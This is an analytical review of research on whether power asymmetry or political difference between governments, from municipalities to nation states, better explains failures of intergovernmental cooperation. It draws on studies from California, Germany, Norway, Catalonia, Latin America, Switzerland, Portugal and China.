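Party registration measures the partisanship of voters, which can differ from that of the officials who make the agreements. Suppose every voter in two cities is a Democrat or a Republican. If one city is 51 percent Democratic and the other 49 percent, their political distance is under 3, but they may elect councils with opposite majorities. If the cities are 55 and 85 percent Democratic, both councils probably have Democratic majorities, but the political distance is 42, which roughly halves the odds of a tie between the cities in the California model.

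Gerber and colleagues assume that officials pursue what their residents want, but acknowledge that this assumption is less settled for local than for national government. City managers and planners also follow professional norms, which may lead them to make similar plans in very different places.

Party is also an imperfect guide to local opinion. Route Fifty (2019) describes a study by Jensen, Marble, Scheve and Slaughter of eight American metropolitan areas, where most Democratic and Republican residents differed very little on local issues. In CivicPulse's report on local officials, *Polarization in America* (2025), a Colorado council member says that the local divide is over "development and density" and that people who agree on national issues often disagree on local ones. Development and density are central to land-use planning. If the same is true in California, the pattern in the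 planning networks may be due less to disagreement about policy and more to caution about voters.

These explanations call for different remedies. Officials who disagree about density have to find a compromise. If they agree but fear their voters, they might start with subjects that attract little attention, or explain the benefits well enough that voters no longer hold the tie against them.

Song, Park and Jung (2018), in *Do Political Similarities Facilitate Interlocal Collaboration?*, focus more on politicians. They studied emergency response networks to see whether political similarity between local political actors, including mayors and council members, affected which organisations worked together. Political similarity increased local responders' ties with other agencies. This effect is in the same direction as the one in the California study, on which Song and colleagues build, and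 extends that finding from planning to disaster response.

Political differences should have little effect on cooperation during an emergency, when help is valuable, there is little time to haggle, and few voters would punish a mayor for accepting a neighbour's fire engines. They may have most of their effect beforehand. Song and colleagues argue that political similarity encourages frequent contact through formal and informal agreements, which makes a timely response possible. Politically distant neighbours might be willing to help but have no agreement in place when disaster comes.

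The two studies could share a flaw even though they agree. Both compare existing ties, and politically similar communities may also resemble each other in ways the researchers did not measure.

### Party against savings in Germany

An experiment can avoid some of this uncertainty for the factor that researchers assign at random. For *Citizens' Trade-offs in State Merger Decisions* (2019), Blesse and Heinemann asked a representative panel of the German population in November 2014 whether they would vote to merge their own federal state with a neighbouring one. One group received no figure for savings. Each of the other four groups read that the merger would save them personally 50, 100, 150 or 200 euros a year.

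Support was 45.8 percent when respondents were given no savings figure, 49.4 percent when they were promised a saving of 50 euros, 53.0 percent at 100 euros, 56.5 percent at 150 and 56.0 percent at 200. After Blesse and Heinemann left out undecided respondents and adjusted for personal characteristics and home state, a saving of 100 euros raised support by 8 percentage points, and 150 or 200 euros raised it by 11. A saving of 50 euros had no clear effect.

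To measure the effect of politics, they looked at how strong the party each respondent intended to vote for was in the respondent's home state. A voter whose party is strong there has more to lose if a merger changes the majority. Support for a merger was about 2.4 points lower for each additional 10 points of the party's vote share. In the same model, a promise of 200 euros raised support by 10.6 points, enough to offset a vote share of about 44 percent.

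Few parties are that strong. The Christian Social Union averaged 52 percent in Bavarian elections between 1990 and 2014, so for its supporters the effect of politics would be slightly larger than that of the 200 euros. The Greens averaged 8 percent in Lower Saxony, which corresponds to a drop in support of only about 2 points. Simply having one's party in the state government made little difference, lowering support by 4 points at most.

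Blesse and Heinemann randomised the savings but could only observe party preference, so the political result is a correlation. They also tried a more direct measure, how much a merger would change a party's seat share. When they gave larger neighbouring states more weight, a gain of 10 points was associated with about 2 points more support for merging, but this was significant only at the 10 percent level, and without the weights there was no clear relationship. Perhaps few voters work out what a merged parliament would look like. Some may just feel content in a state where their party does well.

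The comparison also depends on what savings are realistic. Two hundred euros a head is about 8 percent of what the states spent on administration, and Blesse and Heinemann place it at the upper end of what a merger could plausibly save. If the savings were only 50 euros, even a modest political objection might outweigh them. The experiment suggests that a moderate payment can overcome most political objections, but we can't tell from it whether fear of a larger neighbour's power would be any harder to overcome.

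Another of its results bears more closely on autonomy. A saving of 50 or 100 euros raised support by 13 points among people who did not feel able to take part in a political conversation, but by less than 1 point among those who did. Blesse and Heinemann suggest that people who feel they have a say in their present state have more to lose in a larger one. This concern about losing influence could arise even between two states with identical politics.

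Actual decisions may also differ from survey answers. In states where the press had discussed a merger, a saving of 50 or 100 euros had no positive effect. In the only referendum since reunification, held in 1996, Berlin voted for a merger with Brandenburg that both state parliaments had accepted, but Brandenburg voted against it. Brandenburg is smaller, with 2.5 million people in 2014 to Berlin's 3.4 million, so its refusal fits the view that weaker partners hold back. But the two states also differed politically. Averaged over the state elections from 1990 to 2014, the Social Democrats were clearly the strongest party in Brandenburg, while the Christian Democrats were slightly ahead in Berlin.

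Voters in a merger also decide more than whether to share a service, because a merged state has one parliament and no separate partner that could leave. Studies of municipal mergers reviewed by Blesse and Heinemann find that governments with similar politics are more likely to merge. Saarimaa and Tukiainen find that a merger is less likely when a municipality's typical voter would be further from the new majority. Political difference may matter less for a shared fire contract, which leaves each council in charge of its schools and taxes.

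### Polarisation inside local government

Many American local officials report that party conflict does limited damage in their own communities. CivicPulse's *Polarization in America* (2024), commissioned by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, reports a survey of more than 1,400 elected leaders, managers and department heads who volunteered to answer in August and September 2024. Of these respondents, 87 percent said political polarisation was negatively affecting the country "a lot" or "a great deal", while 31 percent said the same of their local community.

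Starbuck, Lee and Dean (2025) repeated the questions early the next year in *Polarization in America*, and the local figure was again 31 percent. Another 34 percent said "a moderate amount", 28 percent "a little" and only 7 percent "not at all", so about two thirds of officials reported at least moderate harm.

The figures on working relationships are stronger evidence against the political view. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Local Government Navigates Negative Impact of Political Polarization Better than Federal Government* (2024) reports that 23 percent of respondents in the 2024 survey saw substantial harm to relations among elected officials, and 11 percent saw it among staff. The share for elected officials was 20 percent in Republican-majority communities, 24 percent in Democratic-majority ones and 21 percent where the parties were balanced. If party differences alone made it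 hard to work together, the balanced communities should have reported the most harm.

But the survey measured harm within communities, and how councillors get along with each other may not show how their council treats its neighbours. Rival councillors have to keep meeting because they sit on the same council, whereas two councils can often choose to work separately. Where like-minded people cluster, a solidly Republican town and a solidly Democratic city might each report very little internal conflict but disagree about almost everything they could do together.

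In 2024, 28 percent of officials in communities below 10,000 people reported substantial harm, compared with 46 percent in those above 50,000. By September 2025 the figure for the larger communities was 41 percent. CivicPulse attributes that level partly to more expensive campaigns and greater attention from state and national politicians. When a small town avoids a city for political reasons, the politics it is avoiding may therefore result from the city's size.

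One response to the 2024 survey does describe a relationship between governments. Smart Cities Dive quotes the head of economic development in a small Texas municipality, who said that the county was mostly Democratic, the state was Republican, and local projects repeatedly met reluctance to support them. The official blamed party differences, but the reluctance hurt because the county depended on the state's support. A neighbouring Republican county of the same size could not have done nearly as much damage.

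## The view that a dominant partner can make cooperation easier

Dependence on a stronger government hurt the Texas county, but it can also help. On this third view, an unequal group can sometimes achieve what a group of equals can't, because one member has more to gain, can afford to compensate the others, or controls something they need. For example, a state that wants a reservoir badly enough can pay for it without waiting for the counties to agree on their shares, whichever party runs the counties.

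### One partner with enough to gain

The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He was writing about goods that benefit every member of a group, whether or not they paid. A flood barrier, for example, protects all the towns along a river, including any that refused to contribute, so each town would like the others to pay.

Suppose a barrier costs 10. In one group, a city values it at 12 and three small towns value it at 2 each. In another group, four equal towns value it at 4.5 each.

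| | City and three small towns | Four equal towns |
|---|---|---|
| Value to each | 12, 2, 2, 2 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 |
| Total value | 18 | 18 |
| Most that any member gains by building alone | 12 − 10 = 2 | 4.5 − 10 = −5.5 |
| Result without an agreement | The city builds it | Nobody builds it |
| Net gain to each | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The equal towns can still get their barrier if at least three of them agree to share the cost. In the unequal group, the city pays for everything, and each small town gains as much as the city without contributing. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small, whereas weaker partners usually fear being exploited by stronger ones.

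If the four equal towns did agree to pay 2.5 each, they would also gain 2 each. The city's dominance therefore produces the same result as a successful agreement, without anyone having to negotiate. But it's debatable whether this counts as cooperation, because the small towns promised nothing and gave nothing up, so the barrier involves no shared commitment.

The city will also build the barrier lower than is best for the group. Suppose that raising it by another metre costs 10 and is worth 8 to the city and 1.5 to each town. The group would gain 2.5, but the city won't pay 10 for something worth 8 to it, and no single town will cover the missing 2. To get the extra metre, the city and towns need the kind of agreement they have so far managed without.

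Olson's argument works only when one member's gain exceeds the whole cost. If the city valued the original barrier at 9 and the towns valued it at 3 each, the total would still be 18 and the city would still have by far the most to gain, but it would not build because its gain would not exceed the cost. A larger member does not necessarily gain more, since a big city on a hill has little use for a flood barrier.

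### Leadership and side payments

Olson's city acts alone, but Pedersen (2002), in *Cooperative hegemony*, explains why the largest state in a region might tie itself to its neighbours through common institutions that limit what it can do. In the strategy he calls co-operative hegemony, the dominant state accepts less freedom of action in return for influence that lasts longer and provokes less resistance. It gives smaller states a permanent voice in decisions and offers them side payments, which are benefits outside the main deal that make joining worthwhile.

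He contrasts this with unilateral hegemony, where the dominant state mostly acts on its own. It can change policy quickly, but it risks provoking its neighbours into uniting against it, and it has to tolerate extensive free-riding. Common institutions give it more ways to get contributions from its partners. They also slow its decisions, and the payments may be expensive for years before the strategy brings benefits.

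A dominant partner is well placed to make side payments, as the flood barrier example shows. Suppose the barrier has to cross one small town's land, which would cost the town 3. The barrier is worth only 2 to the town, so the town refuses. The city, which stands to gain 2, can pay the town 1.5 and leave both 0.5 better off. Four equal towns that had agreed to split the construction cost could also afford compensation, but they would have to bargain again over who pays it.

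Pedersen thinks the strategy normally requires a medium or high level of fear of the largest state, since a state that nobody fears has little reason to reassure anyone. He cites Germany in the European Union and Indonesia in ASEAN as examples. The restraint that Zia attributed to Indonesia would fit this account well. So a small state's fear of exploitation, which on the first view stops cooperation, can lead the large state to offer better terms. Pedersen says the theory would be in serious doubt if a region built common institutions while fear of its largest state was declining.

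He doesn't carry out such a test. He observes that Europe has the most developed regional institutions and the least unequal distribution of resources, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that credits dominance for cooperation. He responds by giving more weight to the large state's strategy than to its size. He also expects cooperation to suffer when the imbalance is too small for any state to fund the side payments, or so large that the small states feel alienated and the large one can get what it wants without institutions.

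Some of the methods on his list are less friendly than giving partners a voice or paying them. A dominant state can increase trade within the region until leaving becomes very costly, or threaten to shut reluctant members out of an inner group. Both methods may keep existing members cooperating, but a government that already fears exploitation could see them as a reason not to join.

### Why cities share services with small neighbours

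Resource dependence theory, from the study of organisations, starts from the fact that few organisations control everything they need. They form relationships with others to get money, land, expertise or political support. Small Norwegian municipalities are a clear example. According to the Norwegian government's *The Committee's recommendations*, all municipalities have the same responsibilities regardless of population, geography or economy, but they may meet them by cooperating or buying services. A municipality of 2,000 people may need a specialist for only a few days a month, and the city next door probably already employs one.

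The city's reasons for agreeing are less obvious. Blåka and colleagues began with this puzzle because earlier studies had found that large municipalities take part in as many shared arrangements as small ones, and often more, even though they can reach an efficient scale alone. They considered three motives: better or cheaper services, strategic benefits, and legitimacy, which here means meeting others' expectations. Better or cheaper services mattered mainly to the small municipalities. The cities acted for strategic benefits and legitimacy, and might even accept paying more than they would have alone.

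Resource dependence was most useful for explaining the cities, which relied on their neighbours for space and a united front. A small partner can therefore have some bargaining power even when the city is many times its size.

A longer study in Norwegian by four of the same researchers, *Storbyenes rolle i generalistkommunesystemet* (Blåka, Brandtzæg and colleagues, 2023), describes what the cities do in more detail. It draws on about 40 interviews in six city regions, from Kristiansand in the south to Tromsø in the north. Cities started and led joint projects, ran services for their neighbours and held the largest stakes in jointly owned companies, although the extent varied a lot between regions. This is the kind of leadership the third view predicts.

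The two publications appear to use the same interviews, so they don't count as independent evidence. Most of the municipal informants were chief executives or heads of department, who may describe their motives more generously than a lower-ranking colleague would. The interviews also leave out small municipalities far from any city.

### Size and shared services in Catalonia

Bel, Pano and Sebő (2024), in *Joining Forces or Going Solo?*, studied how municipal size relates to cooperation on eight services. They used seven surveys of Catalan municipalities from 2011 to 2022, with an average response rate of 96 percent, and analysed municipalities with more than 500 inhabitants. For each service, they estimated which municipalities shared it with others and how soon those not yet sharing it started. In 2022, 68 percent shared waste treatment, 54 percent shared waste collection and only 6 percent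 shared sewerage.

Smaller municipalities were clearly more likely to share waste treatment and waste collection, and there was weaker evidence of the same pattern for transport. Population made no clear difference for the other five services. The paper's discussion describes larger municipalities as more likely to share drinking water, but the published coefficient (0.90, standard error 0.66) is compatible with no effect. Smaller municipalities also began sharing waste treatment, waste collection, transport and civil protection sooner.

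Municipalities with more debt per resident joined sooner in seven of the eight services, as would be expected if governments look for partners when their own resources run short. But where debt was clearly related to whether a municipality was sharing a service at all, those with more debt were less likely to be sharing. Bel and colleagues suggest that sharing may have reduced the debt.

For the two waste services, they also report that the probability of sharing falls as population grows and then rises again. Savings from scale can't easily explain the rise, because a large city already has those savings. The researchers had no data on motives, but they guess that large municipalities may share services to express or keep political leadership in their area, much like the Norwegian cities.

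The evidence that sharing becomes more likely again among the largest municipalities is weaker than the word "U-shape" implies. If the squared term is the square of standardised population, the probability of sharing stops falling with population about 3 standard deviations above the average for waste collection and about 8.5 for waste treatment. Only a handful of Catalan municipalities are above the first turning point, and at most Barcelona is above the second. Over nearly the whole range, larger municipalities were less likely to share these services.

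This seems to conflict with the finding that large municipalities cooperate at least as often as small ones, but the two results use different measures of cooperation. Suppose a city runs a service for eight neighbours under eight separate contracts. If a researcher counts agreements, the city has eight and each neighbour has one, so the city looks eight times as cooperative. If the researcher records only whether each municipality shares the service, all nine look the same, and neither measure shows who wanted the arrangement.

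The Catalan study also measures each municipality's size, but not its size relative to its partners. A small municipality that shares waste collection with five others like it counts the same as one that relies on a city. The results therefore show that small municipalities often seek partners, but not whether they prefer large ones.

### Development banks in Latin America

Regional development banks lend to member governments for roads, dams and similar projects. A bank's founders choose which countries can join, which determines how unequal the members are in power. *The Geopolitics of Latin America's Regional Development Banks* (Armijo and Rubio Vega Sepehr, 2024) compares three such banks. It measures a country's power as its average share of world output, population, trade, industrial innovation and military spending.

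In their terms, a group is hegemonic if one member clearly outweighs all the others combined, unipolar if one member is by far the largest but the others together could match it, and multipolar if at least three members are roughly equal. They expect cooperation to be easier in hegemonic and multipolar groups than in unipolar ones. A hegemon has a lot to offer and the others cannot stop it, so they may as well join. The largest state in a unipolar group has less to offer, and resisting it is possible but takes effort, so the smaller states may prefer to stay away.

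| Bank | Balance of power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) | Hegemonic: United States 19.3%, all of Latin America and the Caribbean just over 5% | Founded in 1959 and still operating |
| Development Bank of Latin America (CAF) | Multipolar at first: Colombia, Peru and Venezuela roughly equal, with two smaller members | Has lent since 1970 |
| Banco del Sur | Unipolar: Brazil 1.65%, the rest of South America 1.82% | Seven presidents signed its treaty in 2009, but it never opened |

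The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) is an example of a dominant partner paying for something the others need. The United States provided about 60 percent of the original capital, while Latin American governments received almost 65 percent of the votes. Backing from rich countries lets the IDB lend 2.9 times its equity, compared with 2.1 times for the Development Bank of Latin America (CAF). The IDB can also lend for 20 to 25 years, while CAF concentrates on loans of five to seven years.

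In return, the United States gets a good deal of control. In 1986 Nicaragua's left-wing government applied for a loan while Washington was secretly funding its armed opponents. The American director voted against the loan, and Congress blocked all US funding for the bank. The bank's president held out for two years and then resigned. His successor had to accept a reorganisation of lending to win American support for new capital.

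CAF has no such patron, and its borrowers provide its capital and hold all the votes. It kept lending while centre-right governments ran Colombia and Peru and left-wing ones ran Venezuela and Bolivia. When it expanded, its president, Enrique García, encouraged Brazil and Argentina to join at the same time so that they would balance each other. He evidently saw a dominant member as a risk, even though CAF paid more to borrow because it had no rich country in charge. The five founders still held about 65 percent of the shares in 2015.

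The Banco del Sur depended on Brazil, which had little need for it. The new bank was to have $10 billion in capital, while Brazil's national development bank had $209 billion in loans in 2015. Brazil argued for starting with $3 billion when Venezuela and its allies wanted $7 billion, and Brazil's Congress never ratified the agreement. Like the city that values the flood barrier at 9, Brazil had more weight than any of its neighbours but not enough to gain from paying for everyone. The strongest partner failed to commit after several weaker ones had signed, so this is not a clear case of weaker partners holding back.

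Armijo and Rubio Vega Sepehr present their work as developing a theory rather than testing it, and they call the Banco del Sur's failure "overdetermined". Oil prices fell, and Chinese loans offered an alternative. President Hugo Chávez of Venezuela publicly attacked Brazil's biofuel programme while Brazil's Congress was considering funding for the bank, and he died in 2013. Three banks are too few to separate the effect of the balance of power from the effects of these other factors.

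Other regional groups give mixed support. Mercosur, the trade bloc that Brazil formed with Argentina, Uruguay and Paraguay in 1991, has lasted. Brazil has 1.65 percent of world capabilities, Argentina has 0.36 percent, and the other two have much less, so the bloc appears to be hegemonic by the definition above. That it has lasted fits the theory, although the two researchers attribute its survival to the high priority that the Brazilian and Argentine governments gave it.

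SAARC fits this view badly, since India clearly outweighs the other members combined, yet its neighbours limited their trade with it. This may be because a hegemon attracts partners only if it offers something scarce, a condition that Armijo and Rubio Vega Sepehr mention. Latin American governments wanted long-term finance, and the United States could provide it. India may have had less to offer its neighbours, quite apart from its hostility with Pakistan.

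The comparison of banks also conflicts directly with Pedersen, who expects a moderate imbalance to work best, whereas the comparison suggests that it works worst. Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of success. Pedersen is explaining institutions in which the dominant state shares power, and a bank over which Washington holds an effective veto only partly qualifies. But anyone who claims that a dominant partner helps should say how dominant it has to be.

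### Membership without willing cooperation

Critics can accept most of this evidence and still object that a dominant partner gains members without gaining their willing cooperation. In 2020 the United States secured the IDB presidency for an American, breaking an unwritten rule that a Latin American should hold it. Five former presidents from the region protested publicly, and the executive board was bitterly split. The bank kept operating, and Devex's *LatAm development takes center stage at IDB talks* reports that the United States remains its largest shareholder, with 30 percent of the voting power.

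The Norwegian interviews also give the objection some support. Municipal leaders thought cooperation was necessary, but both the cities and their neighbours had trouble with unequal standing, limits on local autonomy and the costs of working together.

Whether this undermines the third view depends partly on why partners find cooperation necessary. In the fire service example, the town gets 3 alone and the city offers it 6, so the town joins because the deal is good. Suppose instead that the city used to send its ladder truck to help the town, but stops helping anyone outside the joint service. The town now gets only 1 alone, and the city can persuade it to join for 1.5. The membership list is the same in both cases, but in the second the town is worse off than it was before the city withdrew its help.

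The studies differ in how well they could detect a reluctant partner.

| Evidence | Outcome measured | Could it reveal reluctance? |
|---|---|---|
| Blåka and colleagues | Motives that municipal leaders reported | Yes, if leaders were frank |
| Bel and colleagues | Whether and when a municipality shared a service | No |
| Armijo and Rubio Vega Sepehr | Whether a bank opened, how long it lasted and whose policies it followed | Partly, through disputes over policy |

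The University of Agder describes a survey by Arntsen that comes closer to measuring willingness. He asked health leaders in all Norwegian municipalities about their joint services, and judged the quality of each collaboration by the trust and agreement between its participants. Both were harder to achieve when more municipalities took part. A large partner may help by reducing the number of partners needed. For example, a town of 2,000 that needs a joint service for 20,000 people can join one city instead of finding nine other towns its size.

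Willingness can also affect what members do after they join. CAF's leaders and outside observers attribute its survival to its members' belief that the bank belongs to them, and they point to the high priority governments give to repaying its loans. Armijo and Rubio Vega Sepehr write that IDB borrowers put considerable effort into managing the politics of Washington.

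## Which matters more when both are measured

No known study that measures both power imbalance and political difference among the same partners concludes that imbalance deters cooperation more. A global comparison of country pairs found that shared democracy mattered more than equal capability, and a study of Californian planners found that ideology shaped who worked with whom more widely than power did. The best contrary evidence comes from Swiss referendums, where voters were less willing to merge with larger municipalities even when the political differences were the same.

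### Countries in regional organisations

In *The correlates of regional cooperation* (2023), the political scientist Ozgur Kayaalp studied pairs of countries and their memberships in 76 regional organisations from 1945 to 2012. Four factors stood out as encouraging cooperation, in order of importance: joint democracy (both countries being democracies), a shared language, equal material capability, and trade with each other.

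Kayaalp takes this ranking as support for liberal theories, which explain regional organisations through democracy and trade, over the realist theory that a dominant state builds them. If dominant states usually built them, very unequal pairs of states should share more memberships than equal pairs, but more equal pairs cooperated more. The study is therefore evidence against the view that a dominant partner makes cooperation in regional organisations easier.

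Kayaalp also found that weaker countries were more hesitant to cooperate with stronger ones in their region. Several of India's neighbours were hesitant about trade, and France, in Byun's account, was hesitant about a European army. This is consistent with the ranking, where equal capability came third among the factors that encourage cooperation, so imbalance does discourage cooperation, but less than the absence of joint democracy does.

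A study of pairs can also understate the weaker partner's reluctance. Suppose countries decide independently whether to join an organisation, and each country in an equal pair joins with probability 0.8. Both then join with probability 0.64. If the weaker country in an unequal pair joins with probability 0.6 and the stronger one with probability 0.9, both join with probability 0.54. The weaker country is 20 points less likely to join than a country in the equal pair, but shared membership is only 10 points less likely. Shared membership is also a single outcome for the pair, so it can't show directly which country held back.

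Country pairs overlap, as Elkhorn's did, because whatever makes Brazil keen on regional organisations affects both its pair with Peru and its pair with Chile. Kayaalp's standard errors (which measure an estimate's uncertainty) allow for this overlap. But they treat pairs with no country in common, such as Brazil–Peru and Chile–Bolivia, as unrelated even if a single treaty produced both, and ten countries that found an organisation together create 45 pairs at once.

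A bigger problem is that joint democracy is an odd measure of political difference. Two dictatorships may have very similar politics, but they count the same as a dictatorship paired with a democracy, because neither pair consists of two democracies. Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues note in *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* that research consistently finds democracies more likely than autocracies to join international organisations. This tendency alone could produce a strong result for joint democracy. In the table, every democracy joins a given organisation with probability 0.6 and every autocracy with probability 0.4, regardless of which other states belong to it.

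| Pair | Counts as joint democracy | Chance that both join |
|---|---|---|
| Two democracies | Yes | 36% |
| A democracy and an autocracy | No | 24% |
| Two autocracies | No | 16% |

No country in this example cares about a partner's politics, yet the democratic pairs share the most memberships. If countries preferred partners with similar regimes, two autocracies should share more memberships than a mixed pair. A measure of joint democracy can't test that because it puts autocratic and mixed pairs in the same category.

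Some new democracies may also join international organisations for domestic reasons. According to *Democratization and International Organizations*, their leaders struggle to promise credibly that they will keep liberal reforms, and joining an organisation can help, especially if most of its members are democracies. Such a government would choose democratic partners to convince its own citizens that the reforms will last.

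Autocracies also form organisations together. *The Rise of Authoritarian Regional International Organizations* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2021) charts the growth since the Second World War of regional bodies with powerful authoritarian members. It finds that these bodies have helped autocratic governments survive, and examines how they exert influence through election monitoring, peacekeeping and development assistance. Fairley and colleagues add that several democracies have wavered in their support for international organisations while authoritarian states have increased their commitments. Kayaalp's data stop in 2012, and another decade of data might change the ranking.

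### Ideology and influence in Californian planning

Adam Henry compared politics and power more directly in *Ideology, power, and the structure of policy networks* (2011). He started from two theories of why people involved in policy collaborate. According to the Advocacy Coalition Framework, they work mainly with those who share their ideology, meaning their beliefs and values about policy. Resource dependence theory predicts that they seek out people they see as influential.

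Henry tested both theories with survey data from 506 people in five Californian planning regions. His method, egocentric network correlation, starts from each respondent's own contacts instead of a map of the whole network. Respondents tended to collaborate with people who shared their beliefs and systematically avoided people who did not. They did not seek out influential people across the whole network, although they may have done so among those who agreed with them.

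Influence could matter only among people who share the same views. For example, a hypothetical planner might have a 20 percent chance of working with an ordinary colleague who shares her views, a 40 percent chance if that colleague is influential, and a 5 percent chance of working with anyone who disagrees with her, influential or not. If a fifth of the network shares her views, influence raises the chance of a tie by 4 percentage points on average, but by 20 points among those who share her views, the people she might realistically choose.

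Henry's results support the view that political differences are the larger obstacle, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that fear of domination deters cooperation. He tested whether power attracts partners, while that idea predicts that weaker partners will avoid powerful ones. If some planners sought out influential people and others avoided them, the two effects could cancel out and power would appear to have no effect. An influential colleague is also less of a threat than a city that can outvote a town on a joint board.

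Henry's study and the later one on party registration probably share data. Henry had 506 respondents, the same number who answered online in the 2006 survey that Gerber and colleagues used, so the agreement between the two studies shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### Size and wealth in Swiss merger votes

Swiss municipalities normally merge only if a majority of voters in each of them approves. *The political economy of territorial integration referendums* (2023) analyses all 1,542 municipal votes on 443 merger proposals between 2000 and 2020. About 85 percent of the municipalities voted yes, but 232 voted no, so 104 proposals lacked the required approval.

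The study measures a municipality's relative size as its share of the total population of the municipalities that would merge. The invented town of 2,000 would have a relative size of just under 5 percent in a merger with the city of 40,000. Relative wealth is the municipality's federal tax revenue per head minus the population-weighted average for its partners. Because the federal tax rate is the same everywhere, this revenue reflects the size of each community's tax base.

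The yes vote was 9.7 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in a municipality's relative size (about 27 percentage points), and 6.9 points lower for each standard deviation increase in its relative wealth (about $2,800 a head). So voters were more reluctant to merge if their municipality would be a small part of the new one, or if they would have to share their tax base with poorer neighbours.

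The effects of population share and relative wealth also depended on each other. Every extra 1,000 Swiss francs of relative wealth lowered the yes vote by 4 points in municipalities with less than 10 percent of the combined population, but made no difference in those with 70 percent. The next table uses the published slopes to estimate how much the yes vote would differ from that of a municipality with half the combined population and average wealth.

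| Share of combined population | 3,000 francs poorer per head | Equally wealthy | 3,000 francs richer per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 points lower | 14 points lower | 25 points lower |
| 50% | 4 points higher | Baseline | 4 points lower |

A small municipality that is much poorer than its partners is almost as willing to merge as the baseline municipality, because gaining a richer tax base makes up for most of the influence it would lose. A small, rich one would lose both money and influence, and its voters are the most reluctant to merge. A researcher who combined size and wealth into a single index of power could miss this interaction, because a small, rich municipality might look like a fairly equal partner for a large, poor one.

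The fear of losing influence has some basis. Harjunen, Saarimaa and Tukiainen, whom the study cites, found that the smaller and less well-represented parts of newly merged municipalities lost jobs in local administration and in health and social care. Voters in the smaller parts also tend to favour candidates from their own area, which is consistent with wanting someone to protect its services.

Miyazaki found less support for mergers among Japanese municipalities that would make up a larger share of the merged municipality, which seems to conflict with the Swiss result. But his analysis left out absolute size. Large municipalities have less to gain from merging because they can already provide services efficiently, and they also tend to be the larger partner. In the Swiss data, too, the effect of relative size was much smaller in models that ignored absolute size.

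The Swiss models include political differences, measured as the gaps between a municipality and its partners in vote shares for right-wing nationalist and left-progressive parties. The effects of size and wealth therefore don't simply reflect those gaps. But the political gaps serve only as controls, and the study draws no conclusion about whether they matter more than size. Like the German survey, the study concerns full mergers, and voters might accept a larger partner more readily for a single shared service.

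### Portuguese associations and Chinese city clusters

Portuguese municipalities can belong to an association without delegating many functions to it, so delegation shows their commitment better than membership does. *Assessing the intensity of cooperation* (Camões, Tavares and Teles, 2020) therefore examines how far members of 25 associations delegated functions between 2008 and 2018. Associations with more members, or with greater differences among them, cooperated less intensively. Those whose members had worked together longer cooperated more.

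"Heterogeneity" here covers differences in population, tax revenue and party. Camões and colleagues measure each with a Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares of each member or party. If four municipalities each have 25 percent of an association's population, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one has 70 percent and the others have 10 percent each, it is 0.52. A higher value means more inequality in the population and revenue indexes. The political index uses the share of municipalities that each party governs, so a higher value means that the members are more alike.

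The population index falls as an association grows, even if its members are equal. Twenty equal municipalities, for example, score only 0.05. The political index gives every municipality the same weight. If one party governs nine small towns and its rival governs the only city, the index is 0.82, which suggests that the members are politically similar. Yet the towns have most reason to fear the city, which is the one member with different politics. The general finding on heterogeneity does not show whether size, revenue or party discouraged delegation most.

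*Conditional Configurations for Intergovernmental Environmental Collaboration in Urban Agglomerations* (Zhang, Yan and Li, 2025) examines whether 20 clusters of Chinese cities had set up formal collaboration to control air pollution. It uses power imbalance in a narrower sense, counting the cities in each cluster that have a higher administrative rank than their neighbours. Cities of different rank have different resources and political weight. The study has no measure of political difference. The counts below come from its data for 2012 to 2018.

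| Higher-ranked cities in the cluster | Number of clusters | Clusters with formal collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 6 |
| One | 6 | 5 |
| Two | 5 | 1 |

Collaboration was about as common where there was one leading city as where there was none, but it was rare where there were two. Rivalry between leaders therefore seems a likelier deterrent than fear of a single dominant partner. In Shandong province, Jinan and Qingdao had competed for years. They tried to start collaborating in 2016 under pressure from the provincial governor, but no joint activity is recorded after he left in 2017.

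Personal connections may explain most of the pattern. Zhang and colleagues measured informal relations by whether senior officials had moved between cities in a cluster. Of the 13 clusters with such moves, 12 collaborated, while none of the seven without them did. Three of the five clusters with two leading cities had no such moves, so they might have failed to collaborate regardless of their balance of power.

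The researchers used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that accompany an outcome. Ten of the 12 collaborating clusters had informal relations and strong intervention from higher authorities. These ten also had either no leading city, or one leading city and a history of working together. The method doesn't estimate how much each condition contributes. The five conditions can combine in 72 ways, and the 20 clusters cover only a fraction of them.

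### Why the rankings are weak evidence

The table brings together the studies of governments and officials that bear most directly on the comparison.

| Study | Partners | Power asymmetry | Political difference | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayaalp | Pairs of countries | Equality of material capability | Whether both are democracies | Memberships in 76 regional organisations | Joint democracy ranks first, equal capability third |
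| Henry | 506 people in Californian planning | Perceived influence | Beliefs and values about policy | Who collaborates with whom | Ideology matters widely, power perhaps among the like-minded |
| Gerber and colleagues | Pairs of Californian cities and counties | Absolute gap in population | Gap in party registration | Reported collaboration | Modest effect of politics, no clear effect of population |
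| *The political economy of territorial integration referendums* | Swiss municipalities | Share of combined population, gap in tax revenue per head | Gaps in party vote shares | Merger votes | Smaller and richer municipalities are less willing, with no ranking against politics |
| Camões and colleagues | 25 Portuguese associations | Concentration of population and revenue | Spread of party control | Delegation of functions | Heterogeneity reduces cooperation, with no ranking |
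| Zhang and colleagues | 20 Chinese city clusters | Number of higher-ranked cities | None | Formal collaboration on air pollution | Rare with two higher-ranked cities |

Only the first three rows bear on which factor matters more, and all three suggest it is politics. But a ranking depends heavily on how researchers measure each factor, and raw coefficients in different units can't be compared.

A common remedy is to compare the effect of one standard deviation in each factor, which in Switzerland was 9.7 points for relative size and 6.9 for wealth. This puts both factors on one scale, but the result depends on how much each varies in the sample. Relative size changed the Swiss yes vote by about 0.36 points for every percentage point of population share. If the merging municipalities had been more alike in size, with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 27, the same response from voters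 would have produced an effect of 3.6 points, well below that of wealth.

Measurement error can also distort a ranking. Researchers can usually establish whether a country is a democracy more easily than how much influence it would have over a partner. If half of the variation in a measure of power is random error, a simple regression finds only about half of the true effect. A weak result for power may therefore partly reflect a poor measure, especially if partners respond to the imbalance they perceive rather than the one researchers measure.

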